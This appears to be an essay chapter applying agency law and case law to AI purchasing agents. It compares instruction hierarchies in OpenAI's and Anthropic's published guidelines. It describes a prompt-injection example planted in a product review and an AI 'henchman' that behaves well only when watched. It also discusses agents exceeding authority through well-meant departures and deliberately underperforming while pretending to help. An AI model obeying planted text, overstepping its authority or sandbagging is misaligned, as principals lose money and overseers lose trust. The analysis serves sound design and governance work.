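Goff's wording was cautious, and European Asian Bank won on another ground. According to the case summary *European Asian Bank AG v Punjab and Sind Bank*, it had sent the documents to Punjab and Sind Bank to find out whether that bank would accept them, then paid out in reliance on messages confirming that it was entitled to do so. The UK Supreme Court has since endorsed Goff's remark. In *Philipp (Respondent) v Barclays Bank UK PLC (Appellant)*, Leggatt (2023) quotes it to show that an agent can rely on its own reading only if doing so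 was reasonable.

The commission agents in Mauritius would have waited weeks for Livingston to answer a letter. An AI agent can send a question in seconds, so it will less often have a good excuse for guessing. Failing to notice an ambiguity shouldn't automatically excuse it from asking. A reviewer should consider whether a careful reader would have noticed the ambiguity, because otherwise the least attentive software would get the most protection.

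Courts can disagree about what a careful reader would have done. In *Hilton v Westminster Bank* (1926), a customer telegraphed his bank not to pay a cheque, giving the right payee and amount but the wrong cheque number. The bank paid the cheque. The Court of Appeal held that the bank should have checked with him. The House of Lords did not question the duty to check, but found that the bank had not breached it on the facts.

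The agent needs to ask only if the ambiguity affects what it will do. Chairs at $5,700 delivered fit either reading of the $6,000 limit, but if the only suitable chairs cost $6,150 delivered, the agent should ask.

### Doubt about whether the order is authorized

In 2018 a fraudster who claimed to work for a British financial regulator persuaded Fiona Philipp and her husband that they had to move their savings into "safe accounts". She went to her Barclays branch twice and ordered payments of £400,000 and £300,000 to companies in the United Arab Emirates. Barclays phoned her before each payment, and she confirmed it each time. She lost the money and sued Barclays, arguing that the bank should not have followed her orders if it had reasonable grounds to believe that someone was defrauding her.

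The Supreme Court rejected this argument. A bank's duty of care applies when an instruction is unclear, when its validity is in doubt, or when it leaves the bank a choice about how to carry it out. Philipp's instructions were clear, and she had given them herself. Leggatt held that the bank's duty was therefore to pay promptly, and that the wisdom of the payment was not its concern. He left it to Parliament and regulators to decide whether banks should compensate such victims. The court let her continue only with her claim that Barclays had been too slow in trying to recover the money.

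The result is different if the order comes from a customer's dishonest agent, such as a company director who is emptying the company's account. Courts had already held that a bank with reasonable grounds to suspect this must inquire before paying, which lawyers call the *Quincecare* duty after a 1988 case. The judge in that case justified the duty as a compromise between preventing fraud and keeping banking efficient, but Leggatt based it on authority. Like Burnand with his dishonest insurance policies, the director has no actual authority for the fraud, so the bank has to find out what the company has authorized. Fountain Court (2026) interprets the judgment the same way, saying that the duty arises when something gives the bank reason to inquire and that banks have no general duty to look for fraud.

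Leggatt discusses an earlier case, *Lipkin Gorman v Karpnale*, that suggests how much suspicion is enough. A solicitor had gambled away money from his firm's client account. The Court of Appeal considered whether a reasonable banker would have seen "a serious or real possibility" of fraud, even if fraud was not probable. The trial judge had accepted that unease alone was not enough.

A bank can't charge an unauthorized payment to a customer's account if it should have checked but didn't. The customer can get the money back without proving that an inquiry would have uncovered the fraud.

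Suppose a message in the office manager's name tells the chair-buying agent to send the chairs to a private house and pay into a new bank account. The agent has good reason to doubt that the firm authorized this, so it should check with the manager using contact details it already had. A reply to the message might only reach a fraudster. If the manager herself orders twenty orange chairs, the agent has no duty to ask whether she is sure, even if it thinks they are ugly.

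A bank is only a partial model for a purchasing agent, though. Payment orders leave a bank very little discretion, while the firm wants its purchasing agent to compare and choose products. The duty of care will therefore apply to more of the purchasing agent's work.

### Telling the principal what it doesn't know

*Philipp* also allows for a warning. Leggatt thought that if a bank had reliable information from the police that someone had tricked a customer, and the customer didn't know it, the bank might be right to tell the customer and check before paying. He left the exact legal test open. This didn't help Philipp because she already knew the facts that she said should have alarmed the bank, including the size and destination of the payments.

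Section 8.11 of the Restatement sets out the American rule on when an agent must pass information to its principal. The agent must make a reasonable effort to provide facts that it knows, has reason to know or should know, if it has reason to know that the principal would want them or if they are material to the agent's duties. The principal can narrow this duty, for example by saying it doesn't want to hear about price changes under $50. The agent also need not pass on a fact if doing so would breach a superior duty to someone else. For example, a procurement company that buys for two rival firms can't tell one about the other's confidential plans.

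If the agent learns that the manufacturer has recalled the chair the manager chose, it should tell her and wait for an answer. If it learns after ordering that the chairs will arrive on 24 June instead of 20 June, it can report the change and carry on, since the new date still meets the deadline.

By the same idea, a useful question gives the manager the fact she needs to make the decision. Barclays asked Philipp to confirm payments whose details she already knew, and she confirmed them. "Approve payment of $6,150?" is a similar request because it doesn't mention that delivery took the total above $6,000. The agent could instead ask, "Delivery takes the total to $6,150. Did your $6,000 limit include delivery?"

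Barclays did stop a third payment, of £250,000, after the police contacted it. Its standard terms let it refuse an instruction it reasonably connected with fraud. A firm could likewise give its AI agent the right to pause a suspicious order, without expecting the agent to detect every fraud.

### Why asking often fails

DeMott points out that an agent can't always solve a problem of interpretation by asking, because asking causes delay, the principal may be busy, and the reply may get lost. An AI agent can write to the manager at once, but it may still have to wait for her reply. She may be on a flight, and the seller's offer may expire before she lands. Her answer might also arrive in an email thread that the agent doesn't monitor.

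While it waits, the agent can do work that doesn't depend on the answer, such as getting quotes or reserving chairs without charge. It shouldn't treat silence as approval. If it writes "I will buy these at 4 p.m. unless you object" and hears nothing, it gains no new authority unless the firm has agreed to work that way, because the manager may never have seen the message. A later section covers the separate rule for emergencies in which the agent can't reach anyone.

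### A calculation for asking or acting

The costs on each side suggest a simple rule. It is offered here only as an illustration and does not come from the Restatement or a court:

**Ask when *p* × *L* > *C*.**

Here *p* is the probability that the agent has misread the instruction, *L* is the loss if it has, and *C* is the loss from interrupting someone and waiting for the answer.

Suppose the firm is keeping some black chairs, and the agent can't tell whether the new ones have to match. It prefers a grey model and puts the chance that grey is wrong at 15%. Returning the chairs would cost $900 in freight and restocking fees, so the expected loss from going ahead is 15% of $900, or $135. Answering a question would take about $20 worth of the manager's time, so the agent should ask. With these figures, asking is worthwhile whenever the chance that grey is wrong is above about 2.2%.

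Before asking, the agent should try to find the answer itself. If last year's invoices show that the firm mixes colours freely, the chance of a mistake might fall to 1%. The expected loss would then be $9, and the agent could order without asking.

If the manager can't answer until tomorrow, and the price will have risen by $150 by then, asking costs $170. That is more than the $135 it saves on average, so the agent should go ahead without asking. If there is no delay but only a 60% chance of getting a usable answer, asking saves an average of $81, still well above its $20 cost.

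The calculation helps an agent choose between acts that the firm may have authorized, but it can't give the agent authority it lacks. An agent with no authority to sign a maintenance contract can't sign one even if the contract is cheap to cancel.

The numbers are very different when an act is irreversible. Suppose the firm tells the agent to delete its old furniture files, and one folder might hold the only proof of a $40,000 claim against a supplier. If the chance of this is 1%, the expected loss is $400. Asking would still be worthwhile at any chance above one in 2,000. Nobody can estimate such a small probability reliably, and an AI agent that has misunderstood the task may estimate the risk at zero. For acts like this, the firm should require approval every time and not rely on the agent's estimate.

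### Whether AI agents ask when they should

The experiments in the last section suggest that AI agents often fail to ask. Vijayvargiya and colleagues measured a gain of up to 74% when models consulted a simulated user. That is probably close to the best case, because the simulated user was always available. A real manager might be busy or might not know the answer.

Answers also help only if the agent asks for them. By Huang and colleagues' estimates, full answers to the agents' questions would have closed less than half the gap between tasks with a missing goal and complete ones. Much of the rest may come from runs in which the agent never asked, though some agents may have asked the wrong question or failed for other reasons.

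The agents that Ji and colleagues tested were hardly more cautious with live systems, so they gave little weight to *L*. A firm can prompt its agent to ask more often, but for serious acts it is safer for the software to block the step until someone approves it.

Asking for approval more often doesn't always give more protection. A manager who has approved thirty harmless steps has little reason to read the next one closely. Suppose she would catch 90% of mistakes if the agent sent her one request, but only 30% if it sent forty. Forty requests would then take far more of her time, and a serious mistake would be more likely to get through.

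A principal's careless click on an approval request can still count as a manifestation of consent, so it may give the agent actual authority. Whether it does depends on what the agent told her in the request. If the agent put a three-year contract on the fourth page of a summary headed "Chair order", it could not reasonably believe that she had agreed to the contract.

### Asking at each step, at set points or afterwards

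A firm can decide in advance when it wants to hear from its agent. The table compares three arrangements for the chair order.

| Arrangement | What the manager sees | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Approval at each step** | A request before every search, quote, message and payment | She can stop a mistake early, even in a system the firm has never used before. | She may stop reading, and the work waits for her each time. |
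| **Approval at set points** | One request before payment, showing the chairs, total price, delivery date and return terms | She decides when the facts are known but the firm has not yet spent money. | A harmful act between the set points can escape review. |
| **Report afterwards** | A receipt and a short account of the choices the agent made | The agent can finish without waiting. | The report can't prevent a loss, and she may read it too late to return the chairs. |

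Approval at each step suits a short trial of a new agent, when the manager is also learning how it behaves. For most purchases, one approval before payment is better value. If a single request uses $20 worth of her time, it costs a third as much as twelve smaller requests at $5 each, and she sees the whole purchase at once.

Reporting afterwards suits small acts that the firm has already authorized and can reverse, such as choosing a delivery slot. It can also satisfy § 8.11 when the principal would want to know a fact but doesn't need to decide anything. The firm can combine the arrangements by letting the agent search freely, requiring approval before payment and asking for a report once the chairs arrive. The agent should still check with the firm between those points if it finds an ambiguity that affects the purchase or has good reason to doubt an order.

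## Whose instructions the agent should follow

In most firms, several people could send the purchasing agent a message about chairs, and they may want different things. Under § 8.09(2), reprinted in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an agent has a duty to follow lawful instructions from the principal and from "persons designated by the principal" about the agent's actions on the principal's behalf. The agent therefore first has to work out whether the sender was entitled to give the instruction. The next section covers whether it must obey every valid one.

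### Managers and co-principals

A company can't type a message, so its employees give instructions on its behalf. In DeMott's example of an invented company, Zoo, Inc., a manager may direct an employee's work, but the employee's principal is the company, and the manager is another of its agents.

A manager can therefore instruct the agent only as far as the company allows. If the firm lets its office manager choose furniture, the purchasing agent should follow her choice of colour. But if she tells it to send two of the chairs to her home for her children, the order doesn't concern work on the firm's behalf, so § 8.09(2) doesn't require the agent to comply. Putting someone in a post is a manifestation by the firm, though, so the agent can normally assume that an office manager may give the orders office managers usually give.

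Under § 3.16, two or more persons may appoint the same agent as co-principals in one transaction. Suppose two firms share an office and jointly tell an AI agent to buy the 20 chairs, then one asks for black and the other for grey. The section gives neither firm priority. Since the agent's authority comes from both, the safest course is to buy only what both have accepted, unless they agreed beforehand that one of them would decide. If no chair suits both, the agent should tell them and wait.

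Section 8.03 forbids an agent to deal with its principal on behalf of an adverse party unless the principal gives informed consent under § 8.06. The agent must act in good faith and disclose the material facts when it asks for consent. The consent must cover a specific transaction, or a specified type of transaction that the principal could expect in the ordinary course. A vague clause in a marketplace's terms of service saying that its AI agent may also act for others would probably not be enough.

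An agent for both sides must also tell each that it acts for the other, deal fairly with both, and disclose other facts that would reasonably affect their judgment. Suppose a marketplace's agent knows that the firm would pay $6,000 and that the seller would accept $5,000. Each side would want to know the other's figure. The agent may withhold the figures only if both sides have shown that they don't wish to know such things. The marketplace could ask them to agree to this in advance. Even then, the agent couldn't bargain hard for one side without letting down the other.

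### How OpenAI and Anthropic rank instructions

An AI agent receives instructions from its developer and deployer as well as its user, so developers have had to decide whose instructions prevail. OpenAI does this in its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record the order of authority it adopted in September 2025, from highest to lowest:

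1. **Root:** rules in the Spec that nobody can override in a conversation.
2. **System:** further rules from OpenAI, which it can vary between products.
3. **Developer:** instructions from a business that builds an application on the model.
4. **User:** instructions from the person using the application.
5. **Guideline:** defaults that give way to any of the others.

The labels are confusing because OpenAI's "developer" is usually the deployer. A firm's own system prompt therefore ranks at the developer level, not the system level.

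OpenAI published a new edition of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 and describes it in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, thezvi compares the new edition with the old and calls the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged". The Spec remains the only source of root-level instructions, so a person who types "I work for OpenAI" gains no special authority.

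A rule's level determines who can waive it. In OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the model should generally make fun of a user who asks it to, because the request outranks the default against abuse. It should still refuse to help a user make a bomb, because the rule against that is a hard safety boundary. The October edition of the Model Spec moved a principle about controlling side effects from the root level to the user level. A user can now explicitly waive it, much as a principal can accept a risk that its agent would otherwise avoid.

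*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* explains that, in the February 2025 edition, explicit instructions override implicit ones at the same level, and then later ones override earlier ones. thezvi discusses an example in which a user tells the model not to let them order sweets on impulse, then asks for a lava cake. The model should check first, but order the cake if the user says to do so despite the earlier instruction. thezvi thinks users should be able to bind themselves more firmly. Agency law is mostly consistent with OpenAI's approach, since a principal can usually change an instruction even after promising not to.

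The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 names three kinds of principal: Anthropic, operators (roughly, deployers) and users. Claude should generally trust them in that order, but the order is not a strict hierarchy. Operators can't remove certain protections for users, and Claude should trust an operator less if it gives plainly harmful instructions. If one of an operator's instructions is more permissive and a conflicting one is more cautious, Claude should lean towards the cautious one. OpenAI's preference for the later instruction is closer to agency law, but Anthropic's rule is safer when the model can't tell which instruction the operator wrote last.

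| Source of the instruction | OpenAI's level | Anthropic's term | Nearest human counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Root and system | Anthropic | A profession's rules of conduct |
| Deployer | Developer | Operator | An employer |
| User | User | User | A manager within the firm, or a customer outside it |
| Text found during the task | None by default | Not a principal | An outsider |

### How the ranking differs from employment

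The deployer is similar to an employer, who sets standing rules and doesn't have to justify each one to the staff who apply it. Anthropic likewise asks Claude to treat an operator much like a fairly trusted employer. A member of the public who uses a shop's AI agent is more like a customer, who can ask a sales assistant for help but can't change the refund policy.

OpenAI has also compared its models to a consultant who has agreed on a scope of work with a client. That comparison suits a user who hands over a whole task, because the consultant needs the client's agreement on permitted actions and costs but chooses much of the method.

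The developer has no equivalent in ordinary employment. A firm that hires a business school graduate can ignore the school's rules, but a firm that uses an OpenAI model can't override the root-level rules, and neither can its office manager. A solicitor's professional rules are a closer comparison, because they apply whatever the client wants. But an AI developer writes its rules for a product it sells, and can change them quickly. OpenAI revised its Spec at least five times between September 2025 and October 2026.

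Some of the developer's rules make less difference than their rank suggests, because a careful human agent would also refuse many of the orders they forbid. thezvi reports that the new edition's account of root-level rules puts more emphasis on breaking the law and exposing private information. Section 8.09(2) covers only lawful instructions, so a human buyer has no duty to break the law for the firm either.

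*Agents Aren't Agents* gives a further reason to put safety rules above the user's instructions. An AI agent could be wholly loyal to its user only if it overrode its safeguards. It would then become what O'Keefe and colleagues (2025) call an "AI henchman", which carries out orders even when they are illegal or harmful. This is a good argument for giving safety rules high priority, but it does not justify a developer in giving the same priority to instructions that favour sellers who pay the developer.

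### The premium chairs

Suppose the finance director has added a line to the system prompt: "No office chair may cost more than $300." The office manager then types, "Buy 20 of the premium chairs at $420 each," which would cost $8,400.

The firm is the only principal. It has let finance set spending limits and the office manager choose furniture, so she can choose any suitable chair up to $300, but she can't raise the cap. Her message doesn't override the rule, even though it is newer and more specific, because a new instruction replaces an old one only if the person giving it has the power to change the old one. OpenAI's chain of command leads to the same result, because the system prompt outranks the user. Anthropic's constitution also allows an operator to divide authority among users, for example by giving one authority over design and another over resources.

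The agent should tell the manager about the cap, show her the best chairs within it, and offer to send the premium quote to finance. It shouldn't ask the seller to invoice each chair as a $300 seat and a $120 accessory. According to thezvi, the new Model Spec includes a note against getting around a restriction indirectly.

If the manager replies that finance has approved the higher price, the purchasing agent should check with finance, because the manager is an agent too and can't enlarge her authority by claiming to have more. The purchasing agent wouldn't need to check if the rule were "$300 unless the office manager approves more", because her order would then be the approval.

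Agency law ranks instructions by who gave them, but a model often has information only about where the text arrived. If the finance director, who has authority to change the cap, types "The cap is now $450" into the chat window, the model may treat her as an ordinary user. If an intern finds the password and edits the system prompt, the model may treat the intern's words as the firm's own rules. Anthropic's constitution likewise distinguishes operators from users by their role in the conversation rather than by who they are. A firm should therefore restrict who can edit the system prompt and give finance a reliable way to record exceptions.

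### Instructions in web pages and emails

While comparing chairs, the agent will read pages, reviews and emails that nobody at the firm wrote. Some of this text may be addressed to AI agents. A product review might say that any purchasing agent reading it must add the $1,500 maintenance contract. Computer scientists call this kind of attack prompt injection.

The review gives the agent no authority to buy the contract. Under § 3.01, actual authority comes from the principal's manifestation to the agent, and the reviewer is an outsider the firm has not designated to give instructions. A human buyer who saw a showroom poster saying "All buyers must also order a desk" would not take it as an instruction from her employer.

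The agent can still use what it reads as information. If it reads on a seller's page that orders above $5,000 require a phone call, it has learned how to buy from that seller. The firm can also adopt an outsider's instructions, such as by telling the agent to follow the delivery booking steps in the seller's email. The agent may then choose a delivery slot, but it may not send the firm's bank password, even if the steps include doing so.

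OpenAI has taken a similar position since October 2025. Its models may sometimes treat relevant tool outputs, such as search results or a file's contents, as having implicit authority if this fits the user's intent and avoids unintended side effects. This permission is useful, but it requires the model to judge what the user intended, and an attacker will try to mislead that judgment.

Even the principal's own words may not be an instruction to the agent. In an example from the new Spec that thezvi reproduces, a user asks for a chicken pad Thai. The model can see an old order confirmation in which the user told a different restaurant about a severe peanut allergy. The approved response is to mention the allergy and ask whether to add a note to the order. The old message is good evidence of what the user needs, but it was written to a restaurant, and the user might not want to tell another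 one about the allergy.

Models sometimes obey planted text anyway. In November 2025, Anthropic reported an attack success rate of about 1% for Claude Opus 4.5 working in a web browser, in its own test against an attacker that adapted its attempts, and acknowledged that this was still a meaningful risk. If an agent met one equally effective attack a day, three or four would succeed each year. OpenAI now lists manipulation by third parties among the main sources of risk, and it said in October 2026 that its current models did not yet fully reflect the new Spec, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. A firm should therefore also set its spending cap in the payment system, where it will still work if the model obeys the wrong person.

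### Whether the user or the deployer is the principal

When a firm runs an AI agent for its own staff, the firm is the principal and the user is one of its employees. It is less clear who the principal is when the user does not work for the firm that deploys the agent. For example, a self-employed designer might rent a shopping agent from a software company and tell it to buy her a chair.

The designer can be treated as the principal because the agent is doing her task and spending her money, and she will expect it to serve her interests. OpenAI's approach partly supports this view. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) quotes the company as calling faithfulness to human intent "the foundation of this approach". But the same report says that users direct the model's work only within limits set by OpenAI and the deployer. An earlier edition of the spec,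 OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), described the assistant as a tool for empowering both users and developers.

Those limits are the main argument for treating the software company as the principal. Agency requires control, and the company can overrule the designer at any time. It also has assets and can appear in court. *Agents Aren't Agents* warns that describing a simple relationship between user and software hides the companies that steer the software. It argues that a provider such as LitAI, a literary agency invented for the paper, should be fully responsible for what the software does.

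The designer can be the principal despite the argument from control. A stockbroking firm may forbid its brokers to buy certain risky shares, but a client who orders other shares is still the principal for that trade. A more useful test is whom the agent is making the deal for. The shopping agent is buying a chair for the designer, so it should treat her as its principal. By the same test, an airline's own booking agent works for the airline.

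A deployer can then limit what the agent does for the user, but it needs the user's informed consent before using the agent against her interests. Anthropic similarly lets operators restrict Claude's help but not use Claude against users' basic interests. If the shopping agent refuses to buy used chairs, the designer has a limited service and can shop elsewhere. If it hides a cheaper chair because another seller pays the software company, it has failed her, unless she knew about the payment and accepted it.

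## When to obey, refuse or depart from an instruction

An agent should normally carry out an order once it knows that the order came from someone entitled to give it. A human agent who disobeys may lose the job and have to pay for the consequences. Chest of Books' *Sec. 37. Duty Of Agent To Obey Instructions* gives the example of an agent who is told to ship goods by one route but ships them by another, where an act of God (a natural disaster that nobody could have prevented) destroys them. The agent is liable for the loss, despite not causing the disaster, because the principal had chosen which route's risks to accept.

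An agent can be just as liable for doing nothing. In *Short v. Skipwith* (1806), Chief Justice John Marshall, sitting as a circuit judge in Virginia, held an agent liable for neglecting his principal's order. Suppose the firm tells its human buyer to order the chairs by Friday at the sale price of $5,000, but he waits because he expects a better sale. If the price rises to $5,800, the firm can claim the $800 difference from him.

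### From reasonable directions to lawful instructions

Under § 385 of the second Restatement (1958), an agent had to obey "all reasonable directions" about how to perform its contracted service, unless the parties agreed otherwise. According to Open Textbooks for Hong Kong's *Duty to Obey* (2016), what is reasonable depends on the customs of the trade, past dealings and the nature of the agreement. A manufacturer may tell its sales staff what pitch to use, but a lawyer may refuse to let a client dictate courtroom tactics. California has a similar rule for employees. Section 2856 of its Labor Code, as reproduced by Public.Law, excuses them from directions that are impossible or unlawful to follow, or that would impose "new and unreasonable burdens".

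Section 8.09(2) of the third Restatement refers instead to "lawful instructions". It also drops the reference to a contract, so it plainly covers unpaid agents. The new wording gives an agent less room to argue that an order was too foolish to follow. If the firm tells its buyer to get three written quotes for a $15 lamp, he might once have called the order unreasonable, but it is lawful, so he should get the quotes.

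The change is smaller than it looks. A principal still can't use instructions to enlarge the job beyond what the agent expressly or impliedly agreed to do, so the firm can't turn its furniture buyer into a night guard by sending him a message. A second part of § 385 also already barred agents from acting against the principal's directions in matters entrusted to them, unless they were privileged to protect their own or someone else's interests. That part did not require the directions to be reasonable, so even in 1958 an agent usually had to respect a ban he thought was silly.

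"Lawful" is also the better word for software, because much of the purpose of "reasonable" was to protect the agent from being overworked or humiliated. A software purchasing agent, for example, has no personal time for a late order to interrupt.

An agent that thinks a lawful order is unwise can object. If the principal insists, the agent can comply or resign, but it can't keep the job and quietly do something else. Under § 3.10(1) of the American Law Institute's text, an agent can renounce its authority by telling the principal, even if the two had agreed otherwise. The renunciation takes effect once the principal has notice of it, though the agent may owe damages if it breaks a contract.

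### Unlawful orders

Suppose the office manager tells the buyer to give the seller a resale certificate, a form that lets a shop buy its stock without paying sales tax. The certificate would be false because the firm will use the chairs itself. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) explains that, at common law, an agent has no duty to follow an instruction that could expose it to criminal, civil or administrative penalties, and that a promise to do something unlawful is unenforceable. The order doesn't protect an agent who obeys it, so the buyer could be personally liable for signing the certificate.

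Refusing is easy to justify because it leaves things as they were. The firm can pay the tax or consult an accountant, and if the buyer has misunderstood the tax rules, the mistake causes only a short delay. Doing something the firm has forbidden is harder to justify. If the buyer distrusts the bookkeeping and sends the firm's confidential invoices to the tax office, the firm can't get them back, even if every invoice turns out to be correct.

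The law of authority supports the same conclusion. An agent doesn't have to carry out an unlawful order, but receiving one doesn't authorize the agent to do anything else on the principal's behalf. For example, the buyer who refuses to sign the certificate doesn't gain the right to spend more money at another shop.

An agent seldom has to violate a ban, even an unlawful one. Suppose the firm tells the buyer to sell its old chairs without warning customers that the gas lift in them is dangerous. He could warn them anyway, but he could also decline to sell the chairs, which protects the customers without revealing anything the firm wants kept private.

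The commentary to the 1958 Restatement allowed an agent to reveal that its principal was committing or about to commit a crime. A human who does this has usually seen much of what goes on in the workplace and can be questioned about the accusation. An AI agent may have read only one email from a long thread, so the case for letting it contact the authorities on its own initiative is much weaker. The firm should instead name someone the agent can tell, other than the person giving it orders.

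### Law-following AI and its critics

A human buyer has personal reasons to refuse the false certificate, such as fear of a fine. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that agency law developed on the assumption that agents are themselves obliged to follow the law and can be held accountable for breaking it. Neither is true of software, so a loyal AI agent could become one of the "AI henchmen" mentioned in the last section. A capable henchman would avoid offences that were easy to detect or not worth the risk, so its good behaviour under observation would be weak evidence of what it would do unobserved.

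Their alternative is law-following AI. In high-stakes settings, the law would require developers to design AI agents that refuse illegal orders and refuse to use illegal means to carry out legal ones. Developers would not have to translate each statute into code, because language models can already read and reason about legal texts. The agents would be "legal actors", with duties under the law but without legal personhood. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, calls this status the proposal's central innovation.

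The idea is partly modelled on corporate law. States charter companies only for lawful purposes, and directors who intentionally make a company break the law breach their duty of good faith. O'Keefe and colleagues think the case for law-following agents is strongest in government, where immunity rules often block lawsuits after the event. Anyone who wanted to deploy an agent there would first have to show that it followed the law. They are unsure when to require this elsewhere, and buying an office chair is far from their main concern. They also don't ask for perfect obedience to every law.

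An agent also needs a way to decide what is illegal. If it relies on its own reading of the law, it may reach conclusions that almost no lawyer shares. O'Keefe and colleagues find it more appealing for the agent to predict how a court would rule, as American federal judges do when they apply unsettled state law. The prediction would have to leave out improper influences, such as the chance of bribing the judge or hiding the evidence. It would also help little with the many rules that bind government officials but rarely reach a court.

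Models have become much better at legal reasoning. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, note that GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B on law school exams in 2022, while OpenAI's later o3 model earned several A+ grades. But exam questions supply the facts, whereas an agent judging the resale certificate needs to know whether the firm resells furniture, which it can't work out through legal reasoning.

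The workshop brought more than forty scholars to Cambridge in August 2025, and many of them looked for weaknesses in the proposal. One concern was that automatic compliance resembles perfect enforcement, which people resent even for laws they support, such as traffic rules. Rules that regulators seldom enforce could start to affect people in ways that legislators never intended. Someone would also have to decide whether agents should follow a law's wording or its purpose, and software would then apply that choice on a huge scale. Refusals could also be discriminatory. A model that had learned that men commit more violent crime might refuse a man a request that it would grant a woman.

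Participants also disagreed about treating AI agents as legal actors. Some feared that this would draw attention away from the companies that build the software. Others doubted that anyone could fairly find an AI agent in breach of a duty without giving it some rights, such as a right to appeal. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that some rights may be necessary, though far fewer than most legal persons have.

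A firm can have its purchasing agent refuse to sign false certificates without settling any of this, since software doesn't need legal status to refuse. The worry about overenforcement does apply to private firms, and is a good reason to keep outright refusal for fairly clear cases. If the agent only suspects that a clause in the seller's warranty breaks a consumer rule in another state, it should mention the clause and let the firm decide. Hernandez Delgado also questions the technical side of the proposal, with some reason, because an agent that passes every legal test in a laboratory may still behave differently in actual use.

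### Well-meant departures

An agent may also want to depart from a lawful order because it thinks another course would be better. DeMott gives the example of an agent who knows the principal has a slight preference about whom to sell to, but sells to a charitable buyer instead. Although the agent gains nothing and means well, DeMott counts this as a breach of duty because the agent knew what the principal wanted and did something else.

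Kent Greenawalt, a legal philosopher who wrote about how people interpret instructions, disagrees and thinks such a departure can be acceptable. His view has some merit. Many principals would not mind if they heard about the sale, and a person who ignored every moral consideration the boss hadn't mentioned would be unpleasant to work with. A slight preference also seems a poor reason to turn a charity away.

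But the principal bears the loss when the agent is generous. The agent also judges how slight the principal's preference is, and it has a motive to think it very slight. If it can ask "Would you mind if this went to the charity?", it has little excuse for deciding alone. DeMott's answer therefore seems right wherever the agent can reach the principal. If the principal has shown no preference and the terms are equal, the choice may fall within the agent's discretion.

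The argument for DeMott's view is stronger when the agent is software, because many firms may be using the same model. Suppose the model tends to favour sellers with good environmental records, adding an average of $20 to each order. A single firm probably wouldn't notice. Some of the firms might have been glad to contribute if asked, but across 10,000 orders the model would have spent $200,000 of the firms' money on a cause they hadn't chosen.

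### Emergencies

Agency of necessity is a common-law rule that sometimes lets one person act for another without authority, to protect the other's property in an emergency. In *Great Northern Railway v Swaffield* (1874), a railway carried a horse to a station where nobody was waiting to collect it, so the railway sent it to a livery stable. The owner refused to pay the stable's charges, and the horse stayed there for months. The railway eventually paid the £17 bill and sued him for the money.

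The English court made the owner pay for the stabling, although he had never asked for it. The railway had nowhere to keep the horse, and turning it loose would have endangered the animal and the public. A sensible person in charge of the horse could hardly have done anything but put it in a stable.

*Prager v Blatspiel* (1924) shows a limit of the rule. London merchants were holding furs that a dealer in Bucharest had bought from them. When German forces occupied Romania during the First World War, the merchants could neither deliver the furs nor contact the buyer. They sold the furs to other people. When the buyer asked for his furs after the war, the merchants claimed to have acted as his agents of necessity.

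The judge, Mr Justice McCardie, rejected the claim. The merchants really had been unable to get instructions, but furs keep well in cold storage, and these were rising in value. He also found that the merchants had not sold them honestly for the buyer's benefit. Taken together, the cases require that:

1. the agent can't get the principal's instructions in time
2. the act is reasonably necessary to protect the principal's interests
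3. the agent acts in good faith for the principal's benefit.

The American version is similar. Under § 47 of the 1958 Restatement, an agent who meets an unforeseen situation and can't practicably reach the principal may do what it reasonably believes necessary to prevent substantial loss to the interests in its charge.

Suppose the firm has paid $5,950 for the chairs, and on Friday evening the carrier reports that it has left them on the pavement outside the locked office, with heavy rain coming. The AI agent calls the manager and her deputy, and neither answers. The agent may reasonably pay $90 for a local company to collect and store the chairs. This takes the total to $6,040, but the firm set its limit for buying chairs and probably never considered the cost of protecting them from the rain. If the manager answers and says to leave them there, the agent has its instructions and the emergency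 rule no longer applies.

The agent couldn't use the same rule to sell the chairs to a passer-by for $8,000, because the sale would make the firm a profit rather than prevent a loss, and it would leave the staff without chairs.

Profitable opportunities can be hard for an agent to resist. DeMott describes a patrol that captures the enemy general without knowing that its own side is holding peace talks. The capture looks like a triumph on the facts the patrol has, but it could wreck the talks. The patrol may deserve no blame, since an agent's judgment depends on what it had reason to know, but the damage would be the same.

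Commanders have good reasons not to tell a patrol about secret talks, and firms also withhold information from their purchasing systems. An AI agent told to order 20 chairs might order 40 because they are half price until midnight, without knowing that the directors plan to close the office in August. An agent is more likely to lack important information when the decision is one made at a more senior level.

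An AI agent should also be suspicious of emergencies reported by strangers. A fraudster would write "Pay within ten minutes or lose the order" because an agent may act alone in an emergency. As with any doubtful instruction, the agent should confirm the story through a source it already trusts. Even a real emergency doesn't entitle it to bypass the firm's payment controls.

### What an AI agent should do when it thinks it knows better

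Suppose the office manager picks a chair, but dozens of reviews mention a cracked base, so the agent expects it to break within a year. The agent should show her the reviews and suggest an alternative. She may have tested the chair herself or need it for only six months. If she still wants it, the agent should order it.

If the agent won't carry out an order, as with the false resale certificate, it should refuse openly and state which part of the task it has not done, so that the manager doesn't wait for chairs that nobody has ordered. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude may similarly decline a task as a conscientious objector, but it should not pretend to help while deliberately doing worse work. A purchasing agent would be doing this if it deliberately searched badly and reported that no suitable chairs were available. The manager would then base her next decision on false information.

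A useful report states the facts behind the refusal and what the firm can do next. The manager learns more from "I can't submit this certificate because it says the firm will resell the chairs. I can place the order with sales tax included" than from "I can't help with that." She can also correct the agent if the firm does resell furniture.

The agent should also leave matters recoverable, which sometimes means not stopping at once. If it is moving the firm's supplier records to a new system and starts to doubt the instruction halfway through, stopping there could leave half the records in each place. It should bring the work to a safe point, keep the originals and explain where everything is. It is best to refuse before starting, so the agent should read the whole task first.

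### Refusal without resignation or lawsuits

A human agent's objection carries more weight because the agent can resign. If a buyer resigns, the firm has to recruit another and the buyer loses a salary, so both have reason to take the disagreement seriously. The risk of being sued also discourages the buyer from obeying an illegal order or disobeying a legal one. Neither pressure works on an AI agent, so Kolt's doubts about incentives and enforcement apply to refusals as much as to obedience.

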